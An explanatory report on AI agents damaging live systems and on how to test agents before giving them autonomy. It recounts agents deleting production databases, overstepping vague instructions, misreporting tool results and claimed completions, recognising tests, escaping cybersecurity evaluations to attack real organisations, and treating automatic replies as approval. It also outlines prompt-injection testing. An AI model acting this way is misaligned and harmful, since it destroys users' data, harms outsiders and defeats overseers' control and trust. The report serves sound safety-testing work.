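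On 27 April Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. Abdelwahab says the customer has all of it back, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) says it was recovered "apparently in full". Reports of a permanent loss therefore predate the recovery, though nobody outside the two companies has checked that the data are complete. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

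The model made the decisive mistake, but a token with narrower permissions, a delay before deletion or a separate backup under the company's own control could each have prevented or greatly reduced the loss. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletion requests from programs, which also protects customers from human mistakes.

### Other lost data

On 28 July 2026, an agent running Claude Opus 5 emptied the live database of a developer's personal website. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) lists the developer's Reddit post and two articles about it, so the case has no independent confirmation. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the agent was using Prisma, a tool that manages the structure of databases, to compare two versions of that structure. Prisma makes this comparison in a disposable "shadow" database, which it empties first,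 but the agent gave it the address of the live database. Prisma wiped all 22 tables and began to rebuild them from an outdated plan.

A filter that only looked for words like "delete" or "drop" would have let the command through, because it was called "diff". A test for this mistake would have to check whether the agent finds out which database an address belongs to before using it. This agent stopped and told the developer what it had done, although Abdelwahab claims that agents tend to keep going after a mistake. The developer recovered most of the content.

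The best-known earlier case is from July 2025, when an agent from the coding platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody may change the software. The user, the investor Jason Lemkin, had told the agent to make no more changes without permission. The freeze evidently existed only as an instruction, since the agent could still change the database. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*, the agent wrote that it had wiped the records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. Replit's chief executive responded to the incident (Nolan, 2025, *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*), and the company began automatically separating customers' development databases from their live ones as a result.

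An agent running Claude Code deleted another developer's whole live system while using Terraform, a tool that creates and removes servers according to text files. It also deleted two and a half years of records and the snapshots he had counted on as backups. Amazon's support staff helped him restore the data within about a day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup*. He now reviews every Terraform plan himself, carries out destructive steps by hand and regularly tests whether he can restore the database.

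In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon's coding tool, Kiro, had interrupted an AWS service for 13 hours the previous December after it chose to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. Amazon blamed user error, saying that an employee had broader access rights than intended and that the same thing could have happened with any other tool or by hand. The two explanations can both be true, as at PocketOS, where the agent chose to delete something and had permissions that let it do so.

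In another disputed case, it isn't clear that an agent was involved. In October 2026 the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an agent had erased the finished edit of a season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige*. The newspaper's sources said the production company, Mastiff, had given the agent access to its server shortly before, according to Digital Trends' *A TV show’s entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent*. The broadcaster, TV4, moved the premiere from 22 November to 2027.

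The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge* reports that TV4's explanation for the deletion of an edited season of the Swedish reality show changed during the day. TV4 first said it knew nothing about an AI agent, then that no agent had acted independently, and finally that its investigation had found human error at Mastiff, not AI. The raw footage survived, but Mastiff's backup had failed. Unless Mastiff or TV4 publishes more, the deletion does not count as a confirmed accident caused by an agent.

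### When instructions leave something out

In several of these cases the agent lacked a piece of information and guessed. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, tested how often this happens when a harmless instruction is incomplete. Their benchmark, UnderSpecBench, has 69 operations tasks, such as deleting a crashed pod or rolling back a release. Each task comes in 32 wordings, which vary in three respects:

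- how clearly the user states the action (four levels)
- how precisely the user identifies its target (four levels)
- whether the action affects a contained system or a shared one where mistakes spread and are hard to undo (two levels)

In the online shop, a precise instruction would be "delete the database copy called orders-test-3". A vague one would be "get rid of the old copy", when there are three copies and one is the live standby. The test system is the same for every wording, so differences in results between wordings show the effect of the missing information.

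After each run, a program compares the system with its state before the run. The run is a safe success if the agent made the intended change and no other. It is an overstep if the agent changed the wrong object or did more than the task required, for example by deleting a whole folder to remove one file.

| Agent and model | Safe success | Overstep | Asked a question instead | Oversteps as a share of runs with an action |
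|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.8% | 27.9% | 38.3% | 58% |
| OpenCode with Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3% | 32.2% | 10.5% | 56% |
| OpenCode with DeepSeek-v4 | 36.8% | 46.3% | 1.7% | 56% |
| Claude Code with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 27.0% | 44.5% | 56% |
| Codex with Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5% | 32.6% | 31.8% | 68% |

Agents overstepped a boundary in 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs. The paper's abstract gives a higher rate, 55.8% to 67.8%, because it counts only runs in which the agent acted. DeepSeek-v4 had both the most safe successes and the most oversteps, because it acted in 83% of its runs and hardly ever asked. It would have ranked first on a benchmark that counted only completed tasks.

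Vague descriptions of the target did the most harm. When the instruction named the target exactly, 68% of the runs in which agents acted were safe successes, compared with 9% when the description was vaguest. Vague wording of the action mattered less, and the possible damage hardly mattered. Agents acted in 65.5% of runs on contained systems and 64.0% on shared ones, whereas an engineer who would delete an old test file without asking would normally hesitate before deleting something on the live shop.

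Agents also exceeded the necessary scope most often on the systems an operator works on most. They did so in 60% of runs on deployment and traffic control and in 77% on infrastructure, capacity and monitoring, compared with at most 38% elsewhere. A change to a shared traffic rule or alert setting easily affects more than the object the user had in mind. Ji and colleagues treat the 77% as a trend rather than a precise estimate because it comes from few tasks.

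The harness also affects how often an agent asks questions. Codex-5.1-mini asked a question in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's own harness, Codex, but in only 10.5% in OpenCode, where it more often stopped after writing a plan. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking easier, but they didn't test this.

The rates don't predict how often agents will overstep at work, because they depend on the mix of wordings in the test instructions, nearly all of which leave something out. The researchers also tested only small or inexpensive models. They used imitations of heavier tools such as Kubernetes, though these reproduced the real tools' commands, output and error checks. They ran the agents without an approval step, which might have stopped some of the oversteps. Ji and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of its permission requests, though most of those requests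 may deserve approval. Incident-Arena also counted out-of-scope changes, but it didn't vary how much the instructions left out.

### Right diagnosis, wrong repair

Even an agent that understands the fault may choose a repair that doesn't fit. Qi, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?*, measured this with a benchmark called R2Act. They injected 302 faults into Online Boutique, a demonstration shop that runs on Kubernetes, and recorded its logs and measurements. Each model read a record, named the faulty service and the type of fault, and proposed one repair. A program then checked whether the proposal was on the list of valid repairs for that incident. The measure is

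invalid-repair rate = invalid repairs after a correct diagnosis ÷ correct diagnoses

Without access to similar past incidents, five models chose invalid repairs after 59.1% to 75.3% of their correct diagnoses. When the same models could look up similar incidents, the rate was 39.5% to 62.0%. GLM did best with lookup, identifying the faulty service 99.7% of the time but proposing a valid repair for only 60.3% of incidents.

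A fixed table that assigns one repair to each type of fault did about as well as GLM. The table chose the wrong repair for 40.1% of incidents, even though it was given the correct diagnosis every time. The name of the service and the type of fault therefore don't contain enough information to choose the repair. For example, an engineer who knows only that the shop's database connections are failing can't tell whether to enlarge the connection pool or correct an address.

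Faults in DNS, the system that translates the names of services into addresses, account for 480 of the 755 invalid repairs. The researchers had disrupted DNS in 96 of the 302 incidents, and none of the five models proposed a valid repair for any of them. On the other incidents, GLM's proposals were valid about 88% of the time and those of MiniMax, the weakest model, about 54%. Qi and colleagues report that plans for DNS faults often omitted the connection that needed repair. Since all five models failed on every DNS fault, the required answer format may be part of the cause.

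The researchers also applied the repairs proposed by one model, Qwen, to a running copy of the shop. All 146 of its valid repairs restored the service. But the researchers counted a recovery only if the repair was already on the list of valid repairs, so the experiment can't show whether any others would have worked.

R2Act shows that a correct diagnosis is not enough reason to let a model act, but it probably overstates the problem for agents because its models got one attempt and couldn't observe the result. In SREGym, where agents could try again, they repaired most of the failures they had diagnosed correctly. Many of R2Act's invalid repairs would also do little harm, such as restarting a service that has a DNS fault, which wastes a minute. Other mistakes are far more serious, and deleting a service's database to fix a password can ruin a company.

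### Why nobody knows the accident rate

The deletions prove that agents can destroy live data, and they show how, but not how often. For that, one would need

accident rate = harmful actions ÷ all actions by agents on live systems

and neither number is known. Companies have good reasons to keep accidents quiet, while a deletion followed by a written apology from the agent spreads quickly. The count may also include cases in which no agent did the damage, as the Swedish television season shows. Nobody publishes the number of actions.

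Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* is the largest collection, with 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera is a security company that sells software for controlling agents, so it benefits if customers are worried. Even if every case is genuine, the count doesn't show how often agents cause damage, because that depends on how many changes they made to live systems. If they made 10 million changes in that time, 188 accidents would mean one in about 53,000 changes, but if they made 10 billion, it would be one in about 53 million.

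People and conventional software also delete data. In 2017 an engineer at GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, deleted its live database by hand, and Ji and colleagues modelled some of their tasks on that accident. Google lost the contents of a whole storage cluster to an ordinary setup program. Showing that agents are more dangerous than engineers would require comparing them on the same kind of work with the same permissions. The result would also depend on whether accidents are counted per command or in total, because an agent that is as careful as a person with each command but issues ten times as many will cause ten times as many accidents.

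Hosting companies could collect much of the missing data. Railway now holds every deletion for 48 hours, so it could count how many deletions customers reverse. At the time of the PocketOS accident, it treated requests from agents, scripts and people alike. If it recorded which requests came from agents, it could compare how often customers reverse deletions made by agents and by people. Counting reversals would miss mistakes that nobody noticed in time, but it would provide a rate, and the current evidence is only anecdotal.

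### Recurring causes and how to test for them

A company can test its own agent for mistakes that have already happened, even without knowing the accident rate. Token permissions and backups work the same way every time, so engineers can check them without running a model and repeat the check whenever the system changes. The agent's choices can differ between runs, so each test of those choices needs many trials.

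| Cause | Where it occurred | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The agent removes an obstacle instead of reporting it | PocketOS | Block a staging task with a wrong password. The agent should stop and report it. |
| The agent uses access meant for something else | PocketOS | Leave a working token in an unrelated file. The agent should not use it, and the token should not be able to delete live data. |
| The agent guesses the target | PocketOS, UnderSpecBench | Describe the target so that it fits several objects, one of them live. The agent should ask which one the user means. |
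| The agent overlooks what a command will delete | Claude Opus 5 | Offer a command with a harmless name that empties a database. The agent should check which database it will affect. |
| Nothing enforces a written ban | Replit | Declare a freeze, then set a task that is easiest to finish by breaking it. The agent should wait, and the system should reject the change if it doesn't. |
| The diagnosis is right but the repair doesn't fit | R2Act | Include faults that a restart can't fix. Judge the repair by the state of the system, separately from the diagnosis. |
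| Deleting the data also removes the backups | PocketOS, the Terraform case | Delete a test database by every route the agent could use, then restore it. |

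## How can an agent be tested realistically without touching real systems?

To test whether an agent would delete a live database, a company has to give it a test database that it can safely delete. The more closely the test system resembles the live one, the more informative the result, but it can still omit the detail that would cause an accident. At PocketOS, that detail was a token that could do far more than its owner knew. If he had built a test system based on what he believed about his own company, its token would have been harmless.

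### Four kinds of test environment

| Environment | What it reproduces | What it misses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full replica: a working copy of the system | The real programs, and the damage a bad command does to them | Real customers, forgotten old systems, colleagues who step in | Months of building, then upkeep whenever the live system changes |
| Digital twin: a calculated model of physical equipment | How pressure, flow, temperature or load responds to a command | Wear, faulty sensors and any physics its designers left out | Specialist engineers, and measurements from the real equipment to adjust the model |
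| Simulated tools: a language model writes the replies to the agent's commands | A plausible reply to any command | A real system behind the replies, so the model may invent consequences | Extra model use for every command, and records that make the replies realistic |
| Replay: recorded alerts, logs and measurements | What the operator could have seen that day | The consequences of anything nobody did that day | Little to run, apart from storage and the removal of private data |

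The live benchmarks described earlier are small replicas. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a more elaborate one, a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government organisation that tests AI models, built it to measure how well models can break into a well-defended company. Even this network lacks real users, a cloud login service, the old equipment that companies accumulate, and security staff who might notice an intruder. AISI also turned off one Windows protection because it didn't work well on the virtual machines.

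Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and expected it to withstand every model released in 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168 in tokens. Building a replica therefore accounts for nearly all of its expense, and a replica meant to be difficult can become too easy within months.

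Replicas also contain mistakes. A wrong router setting let the models reach Zero Energy's internal services from the start. Mathur quotes AISI in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* as saying the models unintentionally began from "a position of assumed compromise". An operator could make the same kind of mistake. If the online shop's test database accepts a password that the live one would refuse, an agent may pass a test it should have failed. Running a scripted repair first, as Fu and colleagues did, shows that a task is solvable, but not whether it is easier than the real one.

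For physical equipment, a second waterworks is rarely an option, so engineers calculate what the first one would do. How good the twin is depends on which physics they include. When a valve closes suddenly, the pressure in the pipe behind it rises by

pressure rise = density of water × speed of the pressure wave × change in flow speed

Suddenly closing a valve on water flowing at 1 metre per second in a steel pipe, where the pressure wave travels at about 1,200 metres per second, adds 12 bar to the few bar usual in a water main. The spike passes within seconds. A digital twin that recalculates the flow once a minute would miss it, so an agent that had burst the main would still pass the test. Engineers can make the test more realistic by connecting the simulated pipe to the same type of controller that the plant uses.

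### Why a recording cannot answer back

Replay takes the least effort of the four, and most companies already keep the records it needs, but a recording doesn't change in response to what the agent does. Suppose the online shop stored every measurement from the night of its incident, when the engineer restored the connection pool at 02:40. If an agent working through the recording restores the pool at 02:10, it still sees failing requests for the next half hour, because the recorded requests failed until 02:40. It may conclude that its correct repair was wrong and try something worse. If the agent deletes the order database instead, the recording still shows new orders arriving a minute later.

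A recording of an incident shows the consequences of what the operator did, but not of the many other actions possible at each moment. Replaying it can still show what an agent concludes from the evidence and what it would do first. R2Act used recordings this way.

### Forecasting misbehaviour from old conversations

OpenAI has developed a form of replay that usually avoids this problem. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, June 2026) introduced it as Deployment Simulation, and *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) gives the full account. The method takes a conversation that a user had with the current model and removes everything after one of the user's messages. The model OpenAI is considering for release then writes a new reply. The simulation usually ends there, so nobody has to guess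 how the user would have answered.

An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI hasn't seen before. A grading model also checks each reply for 20 known kinds, such as claiming to have finished work that the candidate hasn't done. The share of replies that show each kind is the forecast of its rate after release. Once the new model is released, OpenAI grades real conversations with it in the same way and compares the actual rates with the forecasts.

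Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 with each of three earlier models. The researchers used only chats whose users allow OpenAI to improve its models with them, and they left out business accounts, coding agents and conversations with attached files. They measure the error of a forecast as a factor:

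error = the larger of (forecast ÷ actual rate) and (actual rate ÷ forecast)

OpenAI reports that its forecasts had a median error of a factor of 1.5. With an error of that size, a misbehaviour that occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies would be forecast at 15 or about 6.7. The figures below, in cases per 100,000 replies, show how much the errors varied in the forecasts for GPT-5.4. They cover five kinds of misbehaviour that would also matter in an operator's agent.

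| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing what a tool returned | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Claiming to have completed a task without doing so | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Claiming to work in the background | 16.0 | 12.1 | 8.3 |
| Stating as true what its own reasoning marks as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Using the web browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

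The simulation correctly forecast that false statements about tools would triple from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, an increase that reusing GPT-5.2's rates would have missed. It also predicted that the behavior in the last row, which OpenAI calls calculator hacking, would become less common, but it became more common, and the forecast was too low by a factor of 21. On average over all 20 kinds of behavior, the simulation was no more accurate than reusing GPT-5.2's rates.

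The simulation's advantage appears when behaviour changes. For 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation's estimate was closer to the new rate than the old rate was. Across three releases, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of such large changes in 12 of 13 comparable cases. OpenAI's older tests, which use prompts that have already caused trouble, did so in 7. A company about to replace the model in its agent mostly wants to know what will change, so these are the more useful results.

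OpenAI registered its first set of forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026. It then improved the simulation and registered a second set on 20 April, when GPT-5.4 was already in use. The researchers had not yet looked at the results they were predicting, so they couldn't fit the forecasts to them, but the second set came too late to inform a decision about the release.

Most of the very large errors came from differences between the simulation and the real service. Williams and colleagues found this by having GPT-5.4 answer its own users' messages again, which should have reproduced the real rates but sometimes didn't. They estimate that without these differences the worst error would have been about 2.5 instead of 21. If they are right, better engineering can remove much of the problem.

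### Imitating an agent's tools

A chat reply often needs nothing from outside the conversation, but a coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one run to read files, run programs and contact other services. Each call depends on the state of the system at that moment, which is usually impractical to rebuild exactly. Testing an unreleased model on live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict.

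Williams and colleagues therefore had a language model write the tools' replies. They took about 120,000 runs that OpenAI's own employees had started with GPT-5.4 and had GPT-5.5 redo the last part of each, while GPT-5.4 imitated the tools. They gave the imitator four aids:

- the original run, so that an identical command gets an identical reply, including any temporary failure
- the program code as it was at the time, in an isolated container where many commands can really run
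- a searchable collection of earlier commands and the replies to them
- access to network services for reading only

To measure realism, OpenAI showed another model the shared beginning of a run and two endings, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. It picked the simulated ending in 11.6% of cases without the aids and in 49.5% with all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing. OpenAI also had GPT-5.4 redo its own runs with the simulated tools, and its rates of misbehaviour were just within the margin of error of those in the real runs.

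The shop could do something similar with its own records. When a new model comes out, the shop could redo a few thousand of its agent's old runs with that model and check whether the agent starts misreporting results or exceeding its task.

But a reply can look realistic and still be wrong. Suppose the agent deletes a copy of the orders database that the live standby depends on. A model imitating the command line will probably reply that the deletion succeeded, because deletions usually do, and the next query will show the shop working normally. Nothing in the code or the old replies mentions the dependency. Williams and colleagues note that the original run helps less when the new model takes a substantially different path. A destructive action that no earlier model took is an extreme case, so the imitating model has the least information when its accuracy matters most.

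Customers and outside auditors can't see OpenAI's private conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tests the method on WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. It worked fairly well for ordinary conversation, with most forecasts within a factor of about ten. For the six kinds of misbehaviour that the researchers connect most closely with agents, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the others. To forecast how an agent it has bought will behave, a customer would need its own records or results from the developer.

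### Rare destructive actions

OpenAI says that its simulation can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less often than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing at all in a simulation of one million:

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.095

Deleting a company's database may well be that rare.

Williams and colleagues suggest testing risky situations more often than they occur and correcting for this afterwards. Suppose one run in 1,000 involves a deletion. If testers simulate 100,000 runs that do and find 20 harmful deletions, the rate among those runs is 0.02%. Multiplying that by 1 in 1,000 gives an estimate of 2 harmful deletions per 10 million runs overall. Detecting a rate that low from ordinary runs would take an enormous sample.

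This calculation is limited because someone has to decide which situations are risky. The task at PocketOS was routine work in staging that ran into a wrong password, and nobody would have classed it as a deletion task. A model with new tools or permissions may also fail in situations that don't appear in the old records. Tests designed around known accidents cover part of this gap, because they recreate dangerous situations that a sample might not include.

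### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in deployment. If it does, passing the test is weaker evidence that it will behave well once deployed.

Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 complete records of conversations and asked whether each came from real use or a test. It classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. For every group of conventional tests, including ordinary programming problems, it classified between 98.9% and 100% as tests. These tests often contained obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py.

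A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it unprompted, so the researchers also searched the model's written reasoning for thoughts about how someone would check or grade its work. Such thoughts appeared in 0.12% of real conversations and 0.08% of simulated ones, compared with 29% of problems in the coding benchmark SWE-Bench and 62% of tests designed to reveal scheming. These results are good evidence that replayed chats hide the test well, but they don't show that a replica of a company's servers would do so. Newer models may also recognise more tests.

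A replica contains many clues that it isn't the real system. The shop's copy, for example, might have customers named user001 to user500 who all buy at a perfectly steady rate. In April 2026 AISI reported that an agent called OpenClaw, running in one of its isolated test environments, had identified the institute by name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed some of the institute's recent research activity. AISI had taken initial countermeasures against this.

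The effect on a test can be large. If a is the share of test runs in which the agent recognises the test, then

observed failure rate = a × (failure rate when it recognises the test) + (1 − a) × (failure rate when it doesn't)

An agent might recognise 95% of its tests and never misbehave in those, but do harm in 10% of the situations it believes are real. It would then fail 0.5% of its tests (5% × 10%). It would have about a 61% chance of completing 100 test runs without a failure, but would do harm in one of every ten comparable situations after deployment. Nobody has shown that any agent behaves this way, but 100 clean runs could not rule it out.

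In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company, and found no confirmed case. However, two Claude models frequently refused to engage with some of the work, and testers can learn little from a refusal about how the model would have carried out the task. OpenAI similarly cautioned in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

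Evaluation awareness can also make behaviour worse. An agent that thinks it is in a game may do things it would avoid if it thought real people could get hurt. A failed test can therefore exaggerate the danger, but an agent that mistakes a real system for a test is dangerous too.

### Hostile text in logs, tickets and web pages

An operator's agent reads a lot of text written by strangers. For example, a customer of the shop can type anything into an order's delivery note. If the order fails, the application may copy the note into its log, which the agent will read when it investigates the failure. Security engineers call it prompt injection when the model follows an instruction in such text as if it came from the operator. This lets an attacker use the agent's access to the shop's servers without having their own.

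Engineers can test whether an agent obeys instructions planted in its input by taking an incident it already solves and hiding an instruction in one of the texts it will read. The instruction should ask for something harmless but easy to detect, such as restarting a dummy service unrelated to the fault. They run the incident many times both with and without the planted text, then compare how often the agent restarts the dummy service. They also have to check that the agent still repairs the fault, since an agent could resist every attack by ignoring the logs.

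Tickets are harder for an agent to handle than logs because they are meant to contain instructions. The agent should act on a ticket that says "please restart server 3", but only if the person who sent it is authorized to request that. The tests should therefore include requests from people who lack the authority to make them.

A recording is enough to test whether the agent's first step follows a planted instruction. The shop needs a replica with the permission checks in place to test whether they stop the action when the model is fooled. In either test, an agent that resists a fixed list of known phrases may still fail against an attacker who can keep changing the wording.

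### Why the test itself has to be contained

An agent may act outside the limits of its test. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports AISI's finding that every model it tested sometimes tried to cheat in its cybersecurity evaluations, which AISI defines as taking an out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited action to achieve the goal. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of tests. Cheating spoils the result in a sealed environment, but it can harm people who have nothing to do with the test if the environment is connected to outside systems. Several tests in July 2026 had such a connection.

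That month Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, disclosed that autonomous agents had broken into its systems. OpenAI later confirmed that the agents had escaped from one of its internal cybersecurity evaluations. OpenAI says it is building more isolated test environments, restricting their internet access, tightening access to its models' weights and using much more computing power to monitor the models' reasoning. It also says safeguards for models as capable at hacking as Astra have to work during development as well as after release.

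Anthropic's models also reached the open internet during testing, in their case because of a configuration error. Anthropic describes four incidents, all in cybersecurity evaluations built by the same outside partner. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but it was online and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. According to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, no prompt stated which systems were in scope, and each incident involved a single agent working for 10 to 34 hours.

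Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 test runs and missed one of the four incidents, which surfaced in August while the company was collecting material for METR. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a simple filter for internet addresses had flagged. The review found no further case of similar severity. A company that tests agents should expect to need such a search one day, and it can only do one if it has kept the records.

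AISI also had an incident that month, described in its *Incident Report*. It was testing seven models on a hacking task in simulated networks, over 122 runs. It had deliberately allowed internet access so that the agents could download tools, and had switched off the cyber classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous activity. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took 2.

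In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure the reviewer, who refused to approve it. AISI's security team noticed unusual data traffic on 28 July and stopped all the runs within about an hour. AISI has found no resulting harm, but it admits that in several cases only a person's vigilance prevented it.

The test was partly to blame, because in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. OpenAI points out that the prompt named the networks in scope and several systems that were off limits, but didn't explain what internet use was allowed. However, some agents went out of bounds even when they had the instructions they needed. AISI is introducing finer network controls, monitoring that can block an action during a test, and checks that every task has a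 permitted solution. It now holds that containment should never depend on the model choosing to stay within bounds.

The incident also made the test's results unreliable, because the runs were no longer independent. One agent left public messages for others working on the same task, and later agents found them and used what it had left behind. Rebuilding the test network between runs, as the live benchmarks do, would not have removed those messages.

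By the time of the Zero Energy tests, AISI was running models without internet access. The faulty router distorted the result, but the consequences stayed inside the simulation. Besides blocking the internet, the replica of the online shop needs imitations of the payment provider and email service. Otherwise, an agent that repairs the checkout may charge real cards or send 10,000 customers an apology for a simulated outage.

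In late September 2026, Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance, and had accessed public and non-public files. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), which reports this, places the case among incidents during tests but doesn't say what task the agent had, how it reached the portal or whether the files included anyone's personal data. Without those details, the break-in can't yet serve as evidence for any particular cause.

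### AISI's simulation with GPT-6 Astra

After its own incident, AISI tested whether newer models would behave similarly in an environment where they could do no damage. In September 2026 it published results for a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra. Help Net Security reports that Astra completed an unsanctioned attack on software outside the scope of its task in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did. The attack, of a kind Mythos 5 had attempted in July, involves slipping harmful code into a program that others will install.

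The test conditions were far from ordinary use. AISI had switched off the cyber classifiers designed to block such attacks in the released product. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* adds that the simulation had no real internet access and that Astra had received a summary of earlier failed attempts. AISI considers the main limitation to be that Astra may have behaved differently after noticing signs that it was in a simulation.

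The 29.2% therefore doesn't estimate how often Astra would attack outsiders in real work. The comparison between the models is more informative, but completing an attack takes ability as well as willingness, and Sol may have started attacks it couldn't finish. AISI reports that Astra also engaged in unsanctioned attack activity in general more often than the two older models, so ability probably doesn't fully explain the difference.

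Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* criticises OpenAI for presenting Astra at its launch as far better behaved than Sol without mentioning the independent findings, although the system card describes them. Both accounts could be accurate, because a model may respect the limits of one set of tasks and break those of another. An operator would have to test the agent on tasks like the ones it will be given.

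AISI then tried stricter instructions that limited the task to a list of local systems, but Astra still occasionally carried out a complete attack on simulated internet targets. Stating the scope clearly may help, but a barrier was still needed.

Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did. It received an automatic reply to use its best judgement, and sometimes took this as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. The shop's agent could face the same situation if it asks to restart the database at 02:00 and gets the engineer's out-of-office message. A test of the approval step should include refusals, vague answers and silence, and the program that carries out the agent's actions should treat anything except an explicit yes as a no.

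## How much testing is enough before an agent may act alone?

A company has to run even a realistic, well-contained test many times, because an agent that repairs a fault once may handle the same fault differently the next time. The number of runs needed depends mostly on how often the company can tolerate a mistake. No practical number of runs is enough for mistakes that could ruin the company, so the company has to limit what the agent can do.

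### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

If an agent repairs the online shop's connection pool in 90% of its runs, and the runs are independent (the result of one doesn't affect the others), the chance of eight successes in a row is 0.9^8, or 43%.

Benchmarks summarise repeated runs in two ways with confusingly similar names. For an agent that succeeds with probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

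pass^k = p^k

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. An agent that succeeds half the time has a pass@8 of 99.6% and a pass^8 of 0.4%. A programmer who can generate eight patches, test them and keep one that works may care only about pass@8. An operator's agent makes its attempts on the live system, where the first failure may delete something, so pass^8 is more relevant.

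Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose twelve measures of reliability, which they group under consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They measure how consistent an agent's results are on one task as

consistency = (2p − 1)²

This measure is 1 for an agent that always succeeds or always fails, 0.64 for one that succeeds 90% of the time, and 0 for one that succeeds half the time. An agent that always fails is useless but predictable, so an operator can stop giving it that task.

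The researchers ran 15 models five times on each task of two benchmarks, one for general research and one for customer service. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose much more than reliability. The models handled broken tools well but often did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions. Newer models' stated confidence was closer to their success rate, but on the research tasks it was no better at separating successes from failures. If an agent claims 80% confidence in every diagnosis and is right 80% of the time, the shop's engineer can't use its confidence to decide which diagnoses to check. Neither benchmark involves operating software, and the customer service one had only 26 usable tasks, so these results are weak evidence about operators' agents. The newest models tested, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, also predate the best ones in Incident-Arena.

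Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system.

### The rule of three

A failed repair that ends with a call to an engineer costs little. Harmful actions matter more, and a company can estimate how rare they are by running the agent n times and counting them. If p is the chance of a harmful action in one run, the chance of completing n independent runs without any is (1 − p)^n. The usual convention is to rule out every p for which that chance is below 5%. The largest p that remains satisfies

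(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. If an agent completes 300 runs without a harmful action, the company can be 95% confident that the rate of harmful actions is below 1%. The true rate may be much lower, but 300 runs are too few to show that.

A hosting company that runs several hundred shops like the one in the example might have 50 incidents a day, or about 18,000 a year. Fu and colleagues report that GPT-6 Astra's runs in Incident-Arena cost an average of $3.28 each, which gives a rough price for the tests.

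| Runs without a harmful action | Upper limit on the rate | Harmful actions a year that this still allows | Model fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | About 180 | $1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | About 18 | $10,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | About 2 | $98,000 |
| 5.5 million | 1 in 1.8 million | One in 100 years | $18 million |

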